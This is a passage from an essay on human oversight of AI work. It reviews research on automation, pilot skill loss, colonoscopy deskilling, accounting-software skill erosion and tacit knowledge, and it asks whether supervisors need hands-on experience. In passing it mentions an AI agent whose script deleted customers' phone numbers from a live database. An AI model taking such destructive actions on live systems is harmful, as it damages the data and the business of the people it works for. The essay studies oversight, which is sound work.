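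Anthropic's results also raise the question of which work a supervisor needs to have done. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python, a programming language, but can state exactly which rules a Python script must enforce and notices when it mishandles an unusual case. This accountant has done the relevant work if that work is accounting. The second premise could therefore be right that supervisors need expertise, but the worry about junior programmers could be partly misplaced, since supervising some software may depend mainly on continuing to train junior accountants.

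Experienced people are also using AI for work they have never done. For *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues asked 331 Microsoft developers what AI let them do that they could not do before. About 37% of the answers described work that the developers had lacked the skills to do or that would have taken too much effort. The researchers warn that some developers could become "hollow orchestrators" who approve work they can no longer judge, but they did not measure how many already have.

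### Sarkar's study of planning and acceptance

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied 1,000 organizations that use Cursor, a programming tool with a built-in AI agent. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a newsletter article about the study, developers' acceptance rates for the agent's code were 6% higher for each additional 6.6 years of work experience. The relationship held after Sarkar adjusted for role, sector and seniority. But less experienced workers accepted more from AI autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types.

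For the same difference in experience, the more experienced developers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to send the agent planning messages before having it write code, and 0.8 percentage points less likely to ask it to explain code. People who planned first also accepted more of the results. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) quotes Sarkar's suggestion that agents may shift programming from typing code to "instructing and evaluating agents".

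The planning result fits the idea that experience helps with specifying a task, although the difference is small. The acceptance result is much weaker evidence of better judgment. Experienced developers may accept more code because their clearer instructions produce better code, because they give the agent tasks it handles well, or because they check less. Designers in the same study accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, and they are unlikely to be better judges of code.

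The study's quality figures also don't show whether experienced developers catch more AI errors, because they cover whole organizations and don't compare the code that experienced and junior developers accepted. Organizations with access to the agent merged 39% more code changes after it became the default, with no significant change in how often they reversed one. LeadDev adds that the share of bug fixes fell. But a team reverses a change only after someone notices the problem, and the shop might not notice until a courier tried to phone a customer.

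None of these figures shows whether experienced developers reject more bad changes without also rejecting more good ones. To find out, a researcher would have to plant bad changes among good ones, much as Dratsch and colleagues did with the mammogram grades.

### Bosses who have done the job

Older research has examined whether human bosses need to have done the work they oversee. *Why do leaders matter?* (Goodall, Kahn and Oswald, 2011) used data from 15,000 professional basketball games and found that former star players made the best coaches. *Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (Goodall, 2011) looked at the top 100 American hospitals in each of three specialties and found that the higher-ranked ones were more likely to have a physician as chief executive.

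Both findings have a selection problem. Most former players never become head coaches, and the clubs that hire the few who do are presumably looking for more than a good playing record. A leading hospital may find it easier to attract a distinguished physician, in which case its quality explains the choice of boss rather than resulting from it. Goodall acknowledged that the hospital data could not show that physicians perform better as leaders. The basketball result also fits poorly with the view that routine practice is what matters. Ordinary players do the same drills as stars, so an advantage for former stars may have as much to do with talent as with having done the job.

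A chief executive mostly sets goals and chooses people, which is also unlike checking an AI's drafts. These skills may help with AI too. In Anthropic's data, people in management had the highest rate of verified success in sessions that produced code, slightly ahead of software engineers. Anthropic suggests that managers may be good at directing agents, but may also be more likely to tell Claude when they get what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success.

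### Where the experts' advantage comes from

The medical experiments give the second premise reasonable support, at least for detecting errors. They give much less support to the third premise, that people get the judgment by doing hands-on junior work. A radiologist with 15 years' experience has done many junior tasks, but may also have been more talented than the average beginner from the start, particularly if less able colleagues left the profession. Such a radiologist has also had years of feedback, for example from biopsies that showed whether a suspicious spot was cancer. Much of that feedback came after training, so some of the judgment could come from senior work.

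Rank may also matter. A trainee whose seniors correct them every day has good reason to assume the mistake is theirs, and may assume the same when an AI disagrees with them. This would explain why the beginners in the aneurysm study gave up judgments they had made correctly on their own. If so, part of what looks like expertise is being used to making the final decision.

If junior work produces the advantage, most of the gain should appear soon after training. Anthropic's sessions fit this, since most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate users. The mammogram study fits less well. When the AI was wrong, moderately experienced radiologists did only 5 points better than inexperienced ones, while very experienced radiologists did another 21 points better. The ability to resist a wrong suggestion may develop late, or people who lack it may tend to leave the field. The result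 could also be chance, since the top group had only five radiologists.

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' study is the most helpful on talent and survival because it compared trainees only a few years apart. Unless many residents dropped out or admission standards changed, the fifth-years were probably much like the first-years when they began, so something in the training probably made them harder to mislead. The breast imaging rotation, which is hands-on junior work with real patients and a senior doctor in charge, is an obvious candidate. But all the advanced residents had completed it, and they also had more years of lectures, exams and other practice. To isolate the rotation's effect, the researchers would have needed some fourth-year residents who had not done it. They would also have needed a group that spent the same months grading old scans with known outcomes, to find out whether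 working with real patients made any difference.

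## What happens to operators who only watch a machine?

Companies automated power stations, chemical plants and airliners long before modern AI, and they usually kept someone on hand to supervise. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the best-known account of how this affects the supervisor, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. The paper reports no new experiment but draws on earlier studies of plant operators and pilots.

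### Bainbridge's argument

Suppose a chemical plant worker controls a reactor's temperature by adjusting valves by hand, and the company then installs an automatic controller. According to Bainbridge, designers of such systems tend to see the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may have little to do with each other. These usually include watching the controller and taking over when it fails.

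Taking over from an automatic controller requires manual skill. An experienced operator brings a reactor smoothly to a new temperature with a few valve adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. This skill, especially the timing, fades with disuse, so someone who has watched the controller for years may handle the valves like a beginner. If the temperature then swings, the operator can't easily tell whether the reactor is faulty or the last adjustment was a mistake. Takeovers also tend to happen when something has already gone wrong, so they demand more skill than an ordinary shift of manual control.

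The operator also has to diagnose the fault, which takes knowledge of how the reactor behaves. People remember best what they use often, and Bainbridge writes that this kind of knowledge "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness". Trainees who learn it in a classroom, without practical exercises, won't understand or remember much of it. By this argument, experienced operators who now only watch will lose their skills (deskilling), and new operators who have only ever watched won't develop them (never-skilling).

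Bainbridge then mentions "some concern" that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of people who used to run them by hand, and that their successors would lack those skills. People now have the same worry about junior lawyers and programmers. Bainbridge cites no study of a later generation of operators.

Even a skilled operator needs time to catch up on what a process is doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over suddenly hasn't had this time and must act on very little information.

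Watching a machine is also difficult. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can no longer effectively monitor a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm helps, but someone has to notice if it breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Operators also have to judge whether the controller is doing the job properly, even though the company installed it because it does the job better than they do. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the operator can only judge whether its decisions look broadly acceptable.

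Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. Where alarms go off all day, operators learn a lot about the process through their normal work.

Bainbridge's argument makes practice essential, but none of her remedies requires that practice to be a beginner's paid job. She suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that is impractical. A crude simulator can teach the basic behavior of the process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, so trainees should also practice working through unfamiliar problems. The argument is therefore compatible with the weak version of the third premise, that junior work has merely been the usual way to get the judgment.

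### Which skills airline pilots lose

Airliners are a good place to test Bainbridge's argument because autopilots do most of the flying and researchers can switch them off in a simulator. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes such a test at a NASA research center, with 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours.

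The researchers first tested hand-eye skills, or how well the pilots read the instruments and moved the controls. While arriving at the airport on autopilot, pilots strayed more than 10 knots from their assigned speed 8% of the time. When they flew by hand, that figure rose to between 15% and 23%, and altitude errors of more than 300 feet rose from 2% to 10%. With so few pilots, these differences could be due to chance. The pilots had more trouble when they broke off a landing and climbed away. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they missed the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases, compared with 2 of 32 in the other.

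Casner and colleagues concluded that these skills were rusty but mostly intact, even though the pilots rarely used them in full. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practiced with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make, turned off.

The pilots did worse at the thinking that goes with manual flight. A flight management computer normally tracks the plane's position and moves on to the next leg of the route. The researchers took it away and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacons, which none of them had practiced recently. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the equipment. But seven misjudged the point where they had to abandon the landing by at least two nautical miles, six then flew the wrong heading, and three had descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no errors. Most of the trouble came from losing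 track of the plane's position and what to do next.

Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that would have announced instrument failures, then made instruments fail. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five did not check it against the other altimeters, and 12 drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When the heading indicator gave a wrong heading, 15 noticed but only nine worked out the problem. When every airspeed reading was false, all the pilots noticed, and 15 eventually diagnosed it. By then, 15 had followed the false readings until the stall warning shook the control column, and half the pilots had set it off four or more times.

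In the terms used earlier for AI supervision, the pilots were good at detecting problems but much less reliable at diagnosing and repairing them. Pilots who said their airline's refresher training sometimes included puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest, perhaps because such training covers only a few familiar failures.

The study did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers or compare them with pilots who had always flown without automation. Their loss of skill is inferred from their training, since all 16 said they had practiced radio navigation a good deal when they learned to fly. An older experiment that Casner and colleagues describe gives stronger evidence because it trained people to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and retested them. Their hand-eye skills held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to recognize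 abnormal situations declined significantly.

The 747 pilots had also spent about a quarter of their flight time, on average thousands of hours, in planes without a flight management computer. They were much like Bainbridge's former manual operators, whose skills were supposed to keep automated systems safe for the time being. If even these pilots struggled, having once had the skill is not enough to keep a supervisor competent.

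### Recent practice and total experience

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested more pilots and measured smaller errors. A European airline randomly selected 126 of its pilots, and each flew a ten-minute approach to Munich in a simulator. The autopilot and flight director had failed, the wind was gusty and the clouds were low. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, used the same data and described the four groups:

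| Pilots | Number | Average flight hours | Years since flight school | Landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 3,438 | 5.8 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 11,276 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 7,204 | 12.2 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 14,969 | 24.4 | 3.5 |

The short-haul pilots stayed closer to the ideal flight path than the long-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flight hours or years since flight school. The long-haul captains had over four times the flight hours of the short-haul first officers, but this experience did not make up for landing a plane only three or four times a month.

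The short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320 and the long-haul pilots the larger A340, so the type of plane could explain some of the difference. Haslbeck and colleagues acknowledge this, but think pilots can control the two with similar precision because Airbus designed them to handle alike. Long-haul pilots also get little practice partly because they make few flights, so the result is better evidence about disuse in general than about automation.

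These findings conflict with Casner and colleagues' less than they seem to, because the 747 study counted only large deviations. Its pilots could have become less precise without making an error that counted. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) also found that hand-flying had suffered. Thirty airline pilots flew five basic maneuvers without automation and performed below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. A loss of precision also fits Bainbridge's expectation that fine timing in particular would fade.

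To review an AI's draft, a lawyer needs skills closer to those the 747 pilots struggled with most, such as keeping track of where a task stands and checking a suspicious reading against a second source. The lawyer doesn't need fine timing. The aviation evidence is therefore more worrying for AI supervision than the headline result, that pilots can still fly by hand, suggests.

The results for the short-haul first officers are also some evidence about Bainbridge's later generations of operators. These pilots had left flight school less than six years earlier and had spent about 70% of their flight hours in the highly automated A320. The captains on the same planes had three times as many flight hours and about as many recent landings, yet rank and age had only minor effects on precision. So pilots who began their careers in automated planes could still learn to fly them by hand if flight school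 taught them how and they made regular landings afterward. The study did not test whether they could navigate without the computer or diagnose a failed instrument.

In 2009, the automatic system on Air France flight 447 handed control to the crew shortly after it detected faulty airspeed readings, and the plane stalled and fell into the Atlantic. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* presents this as skill degradation, but the contributing cause it quotes from the accident report is "The absence of any training, at high altitude, in manual aeroplane handling". Pilots can't lose a skill they were never taught, so in this respect the crash looks more like never-skilling. An airline could also fill that gap with simulator training, without changing anyone's career.

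### Out of the loop

Losing a skill takes months or years, but watching a machine instead of controlling it also makes an operator worse at detecting failures right away. Researchers call a person who monitors a system without controlling it "out of the loop". *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) cites experiments in which Wickens and Kessel found that operators detected failures better when controlling a system by hand than when monitoring an automated one. This is likely because someone adjusting a reactor's valves sees how the reactor responds to each adjustment, while someone watching an automatic controller has fewer clues.

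This is a different problem from a lack of skill, since a supervisor who spent ten years operating the valves would presumably also notice less when only watching. If an expert misses an AI agent's error for this reason, more junior work would not have helped, but a more active role in the task might have.

Automation doesn't always make people less attentive, however. Bainbridge describes experiments by Ephrath and Young in which manual control gave better results on a single simple task, but an autopilot gave better results in a busier cockpit simulator. In another study, by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the plane were abnormal, but more deeply when the plane itself had an emergency. According to Bainbridge, Johannsen and Rouse suggested that the autopilot freed pilots to think in an emergency. An AI agent might similarly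 help an overloaded supervisor but make one with little else to do less attentive.

Checking a machine can also take more effort than the machine saves. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too. An expert who mentally redrafts every AI contract before approving it would be in the same position, though the redrafting might help preserve the expert's skill.

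### How regulators keep pilots in practice

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has advised airlines for over a decade to let pilots fly by hand. *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a safety alert, cited an analysis of flight data that found an increase in manual handling errors. It encouraged airlines to give pilots opportunities to practice when their workload was low. *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) suggested occasionally hand-flying entire departures and arrivals, and possibly whole flights. It lists the study by Casner and colleagues as related guidance.

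The fullest current version, the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), says that pilots must be able to fly by hand at any time, even for a whole flight, and should practice in the simulator and on ordinary passenger flights. The captain decides when conditions are suitable. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours of hand-flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

This guidance is not legally binding, but separate rules require airlines to train pilots in certain hand-flown maneuvers, such as recovering from a stall. The FAA also cautions that pilots know many of the standard exercises so well that their performance may not reflect their real skill. It recommends adding unexpected exercises, which makes sense given how little refresher training seemed to help the 747 pilots.

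The European regulator, EASA, recommends that pilots balance using automation with maintaining manual skills, but does not require it. It is unclear how well this advice works. In a survey of 23 airlines described in Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, 30% admitted they had limited knowledge of how well their pilots could fly by hand.

Pilots may get even fewer chances to practice. According to the FAA's 2022 guidance, they usually fly by hand only during takeoff and landing. Daleo (2026) reported in *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System* that the agency is now working on criteria for a system that would automate takeoff too, reportedly the first for commercial passenger jets.

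Some doctors want to copy what aviation does. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* recommends that surgeons in training keep up their ability to work without AI and be tested on it periodically. (The next section covers whether doctors who use AI do lose skill.) In many other professions, this would cost more than it does in aviation. A pilot who hand-flies a quiet approach would otherwise be watching the autopilot, so the airline pays little extra. A law firm that has its partners draft some contracts themselves gives up the hours AI would have saved.

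### From the cockpit to the finished draft

The largest difference between taking over a plane and reviewing an AI's draft is time. A law partner who is unsure about a clause can look up the law, ask a colleague or come back to it tomorrow. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. The partner also doesn't need to have watched the draft being written, since the whole contract is on the page. Bainbridge's points about sudden takeovers therefore apply only weakly to reviewing documents.

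They apply better to AI agents that act on live systems. The engineer whose agent deleted the phone numbers has to stop further damage while new orders are coming in. Reviewers also have little time for each item if the AI produces more than they can read, as Hochstein calculated for Anthropic's agents.

However, an AI's errors can be harder to see than a cockpit failure. Even with the warnings disabled, the 747 pilots noticed 47 of the 48 instrument failures. They could compare the instrument readings with what they expected the plane to do, and the control column shook if they got too slow. A partner reviewing a contract gets no such warning, because a language model can write a harmful clause as fluently as a good one. The partner has to suspect a problem unprompted, which probably takes knowledge of contracts. Bainbridge described a version of this problem when she warned that automatic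 control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until it is too late. She recommended that automatic systems fail obviously.

Her point about attention partly applies to reviewing AI drafts. The half-hour limit comes from studies of people watching for rare signals, and reading a contract is a more active task. But a partner who has found nothing wrong in the last 200 drafts has little reason to read the next one closely, and can sign it without absorbing it, just as an operator can copy down numbers without taking them in.

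The claim that monitoring a superior computer is impossible seems too strong for much AI work, because people can often check a result without following how the machine reached it. The engineer could have run the script on a copy of the real database and counted the blank phone numbers without understanding the code, though someone would still have had to think of that check.

Reviewers may need more deliberate training as AI improves. An AI that makes frequent mistakes gives its reviewers regular practice at finding them, much as frequent alarms keep plant operators in practice. If the mistakes become rare, reviewers will get less practice, and the mistakes that remain may be the hardest to spot. At the same time, the AI's good record could make the training look like an unnecessary expense.

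Most of this research studies people who once had the skill, so it offers only indirect evidence about people who never learned it. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings assume pilots first mastered manual flying, and might not hold if pilot training changes. A direct test would need pilots who had relied on automation since their first lesson. Such pilots are unlikely to exist as long as regulators expect every airline pilot to be able to fly by hand.

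## Do experts lose skill after working with AI?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through a patient's large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes any they find. AI systems can now analyze the video and draw boxes around possible growths. The doctor must judge whether each box is right and spot any growths the AI misses. If working with the AI makes doctors worse at finding growths unaided, it also makes them worse at supervising it.

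*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for a decline in doctors' skill at four centers in Poland. The centers introduced an AI system in late 2021 as part of a trial. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those from AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each center after the AI arrived, while the doctors were getting used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience.

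The researchers measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Nobody can count the growths a doctor missed, but if two groups of patients are alike, a lower rate in one suggests doctors missed more there. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer after a colonoscopy or to die of it. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (Henry and East, 2026) says this is probably because the rate reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel wall.

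| Colonoscopies | Number | Adenoma or cancer found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| Afterward, AI off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| Afterward, AI on | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

After doctors had worked with AI, their detection rate without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients in the two periods were alike, the doctors were missing growths in about a fifth of the people in whom they would previously have found one. With the AI on, their detection rate was 25.3%, no better than before they had ever used it, although the difference from 28.4% could be chance.

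The missed growths were probably not the most dangerous ones. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per patient as before, and eight cancers after the AI arrived compared with six before. The gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique explains in UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* that cancers and large growths are easier to see, and cautions that the study does not show any effect on deaths.

### Other explanations for the decline

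The centers became much busier at about the same time, going from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening program in January 2022, so the centers used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the heavier workload alone might have led tired or hurried doctors to find fewer adenomas.

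Doctors do most of their searching while they withdraw the camera, but the researchers had no records of how long this took. Such records could have shown whether doctors were hurrying. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap and also worries that the two groups of patients differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Patients seen after the AI arrived were slightly younger, and more of them were men. The decline was about as large after adjusting for age and sex, but people from a waiting list may differ from earlier patients in other ways. The records did not give the reason for the colonoscopy for more than a third of the patients.

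The results on AI days are compatible with the workload explanation, but also with doctors searching less carefully. In randomized trials, AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points on average, so doctors with undiminished skill and a normal schedule might have been expected to find adenomas in well over 30% of patients when using it. The doctors in the study found them in 25.3%, which could mean that something lowered detection both with and without AI. Less careful searching would lower detection even with AI, since the AI can mark only what the camera shows. Budzyń and colleagues add that if AI does weaken doctors' unaided searching, some of those trials may have overstated its benefit by comparing it with the unaided work of doctors whose skill it had already reduced.

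The decline was also much larger among the five women doctors, whose unaided detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall rate would have fallen only to about 26%. Budzyń and colleagues do not explain this difference, which may have more to do with these particular doctors or their patients than with AI.

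Siddique concludes that the best doctors have the most to lose, because the rates at the two centers with the highest rates fell by 12 and 8 points, while those at the other two fell by 4 and 1. But a center with an unusually high rate over three months will tend to have a lower one over the next three whatever it does, which could explain why the highest rates fell furthest. It does not explain the fall in the average, unless all four centers had unusually high rates in the first three months.

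### Lost skill or less careful searching?

Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they had changed their habits instead. The procedure counts support this, since the doctors did nearly as many colonoscopies without AI in the second period (at least 648) as in the first (795). If AI caused the decline, it probably did so without much loss of practice, so "deskilling" is a doubtful name for it.

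Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved around the screen less when AI was marking growths. In a letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov interpret this as doctors waiting for a box to appear instead of searching. They worry that trainees who start out waiting for the box may never learn to search properly.

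van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another letter under the study's own title, prefer the term "skill reallocation". If the AI reliably spots growths, a doctor can sensibly spend less effort on scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. It is a reasonable description of what ought to happen, but the Polish study did not measure whether the doctors got better at anything else. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for trials to find out whether the effect is real.

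### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report such a trial from Norway in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) Each doctor did a series of colonoscopies without AI, then one with it, then another without it. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% after they stopped. Between the first and last series, three of them got better and three got worse.

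These differences are small enough to be chance, but the trial's margin of error also allows for a moderate loss, with a fall to about 23%. The trial didn't count growths under 5 millimeters, so it could have missed a decline like the Polish one if that decline mostly involved very small adenomas. The AI also did not help the experienced doctors find more growths, so they may have paid it little attention, which would make them unlikely to become dependent on it.

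Pedersen and colleagues suggest the two results differ because they tested doctors after the AI had been removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. If so, the harm might be a lapse that ends when the AI is removed.

A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one hospital that had AI in half its colonoscopy rooms, so they too worked both with and without it. Their unaided detection did not decline over three years. According to the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived kept improving in unaided colonoscopies, while the others' detection did not change significantly. However, doctors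 may improve over three years anyway, and Pedersen and colleagues point out that this could hide a loss of skill.

Henry and East point out a more worrying result in the Japanese data, where doctors found 31 invasive cancers without the AI and only 16 with it, in equally large groups of patients. They suggest that the AI's boxes may distract doctors with trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answer that differences between the patients are a likelier explanation, because the numbers are small and the cancers averaged about 2 centimeters across. The dispute is about how doctors perform with AI, but it also affects how to measure their skill. If AI mostly adds tiny adenomas to the count, a high detection rate with AI may not mean that the doctor searched thoroughly.

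The Polish study found a decline in unaided detection, but two other studies did not, so its figure is a poor estimate of how AI affects experienced doctors in general. The Polish study still gets more attention than the other two. *Augmentation or erosion?*, published in October 2026, relies on it alone for direct evidence about doctors' unaided skill after using AI.

### Accountants who forgot a task

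A Finnish accounting firm is a clearer case of lost knowledge, although its software followed fixed rules and was not AI in the current sense. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) interviewed people at the firm for *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*. One of the firm's tasks was to track how its clients' equipment lost value. If a client buys a van, the accountant spreads the cost over several years. Finnish rules allow the amount in the client's accounts to differ from the amount on its tax return, and the accountant has to keep track of the difference for each item.

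According to the 2023 paper, a specialized program did these calculations and filled in the tax forms for seven years. The firm then replaced it with a general accounting system to simplify its IT. The accountants had to do much of the work in spreadsheets, and some found that they no longer knew how.

The researchers' earlier paper on the firm, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), explains why nobody had noticed. The program worked, and neither the tax office nor the auditors complained about its reports. When the tax office asked about an unusual case, the program had often already printed the answer. The accountants went to training sessions on new tax rules but got little out of them, because they knew the program would soon include the changes. They rarely opened the program's built-in guide to its calculations, and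 one of them joked that "the software was so perfect" that there was no need to think about such things.

Assisted performance therefore stayed high while unaided performance declined, and the firm's normal work didn't measure the decline. The 2023 paper describes this as a vicious circle in which people who rely on a program check its output less and stop keeping up their own knowledge, which makes them rely on it more.

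The loss also affected how the accountants specified the new system. They had a chance to request features before the switch, but they could not name everything the old program did. It had been allocating certain depreciation differences to the right items without their knowledge. The new system did not do this, and nobody did it by hand. By the time the accountants noticed that the balance sheet did not add up, two years of these entries were missing. A supervisor who doesn't know that a step exists can't ask an AI agent to include it or notice that the agent has skipped it.

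This evidence comes from a single firm, and the researchers relied on the accountants' memories instead of testing their skill. For the 2018 paper, they found only three people who had used both the old program and the new system. One of the three had never done the work by hand, so that accountant had never learned the skill (never-skilling) rather than lost it (deskilling). The new system would also have caused some confusion even if everyone had kept their knowledge. Still, the missing entries are better evidence than people's opinions of their own abilities.

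### Worry is not a measurement

In June 2026, Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reported a survey in which 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Like the Anthropic engineers who felt they were getting rusty, they may be right, but the survey does not show that they have lost any skill. The survey might even understate the problem, since the accountants did not realize what they had forgotten until the program was gone.

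Scientific American also presents a trial with 52 software engineers as evidence that AI erodes programmers' abilities. The trial tested what the engineers had learned from a new task, so it doesn't show whether they lost skills they already had.

Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists became worse at detecting cancers on mammograms when they expected AI support. The experiment measured unaided reading, but the effect resembles the inattention that Osmani suspected in the Polish doctors more than a loss of skill. Expecting help is enough to cause it, so it could appear on the first day of working with AI.

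### How fast skill goes, and how to get it back

Habits of attention and knowledge of procedures seem to fade at different speeds. If AI did cause the Polish decline, the doctors' searching got worse within about three months, even with regular unaided practice. The accountants forgot their procedures over years in which they hardly practiced. Nobody tested them during those years, so they may have forgotten much of what they knew early on. In the older experiment that Casner and colleagues described, memory for flying procedures faded within four months.

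Attention should also be easier to restore than skill, since a doctor who has stopped searching carefully may only need a reason to start again. The Norwegian results fit this, but they come from different doctors, whose attention may never have lapsed. A better test would be to take the AI away from the Polish doctors and see whether their detection rate returned to 28%.

The accountants recovered, but it took a lot of work. They studied the regulations, worked out the old program's logic from its past reports and wrote manuals for each other. The firm sent them on courses and paid the program's maker for advice on the hardest cases. Much of this depended on knowledge that other people still had. The episode frustrated their manager, but he or she thought the team had become more competent because it now had to understand the numbers. *What happens when we outsource boring but important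 work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) reports that the manager still considered the software highly beneficial and blamed the trouble on complacency.

To keep doctors from losing skills, van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling regular work or simulator practice with the AI off, and measuring performance with and without it separately. Separate measurement would have exposed the accountants' problem years earlier. The case for AI-free days is weaker, because the Polish doctors already had them and their detection fell on those days. If AI was responsible, turning it off now and then did not protect them. They might also have needed feedback, such as a second doctor reviewing the video and pointing out what they had missed.

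## Can judgment be learned without doing the job?

The strong version of the third premise is that people can learn to judge contracts, code or scans only by first producing them as beginners at work. The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic reason for believing something like this. He observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, people can pick a face out of a crowd without being able to say how. He argued in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that a skill nobody can spell out passes only by example, from master to apprentice. If law partners can't write down what makes a clause look wrong, associates have to learn it by working beside them.

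But this doesn't show that the apprentice needs a job. People learn to recognize faces by seeing them, without having to draw any. Polanyi also mentioned that the police had found a way for witnesses to convey what they couldn't describe, by choosing from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. So people can convey some of what they can't put into words if someone asks in the right way.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, by Kahneman and Klein, describes nurses in newborn intensive care units who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular babies and compiled a list of warning signs. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. After confirming the findings with nurses at another hospital,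 researchers turned them into a course for new nurses. Kahneman and Klein give no figures on how well those nurses did afterward. The course also depended on nurses who had learned the signs at the bedside, so a profession that wants to copy it has to question its experts before they retire.

### Practice is not the same as work

People who believe in learning by doing often cite the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson, whose research inspired the popular rule that mastery takes 10,000 hours. But when Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer introduced the idea of deliberate practice in 1993, they meant exercises designed specifically to improve a person's performance, not time on the job. A teacher ideally sets these exercises, and the learner gets immediate feedback and the chance to try again. The researchers wrote that jobs are "far from optimal" for learning, because mistakes in paid work are expensive,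 which leads people to stick to methods they already trust.

They give the example of a baseball batter, who may face only 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour game, with perhaps one or two relevant to a particular weakness, but can face several hundred in three hours of practice with a dedicated pitcher. They also mention typesetters who had about ten years' experience but still improved by between 58% and 97% in 20 weeks once a bonus rewarded better performance. Similarly, an associate might come across a badly worded liability clause twice a year, while a teacher could set twenty as exercises in an afternoon.

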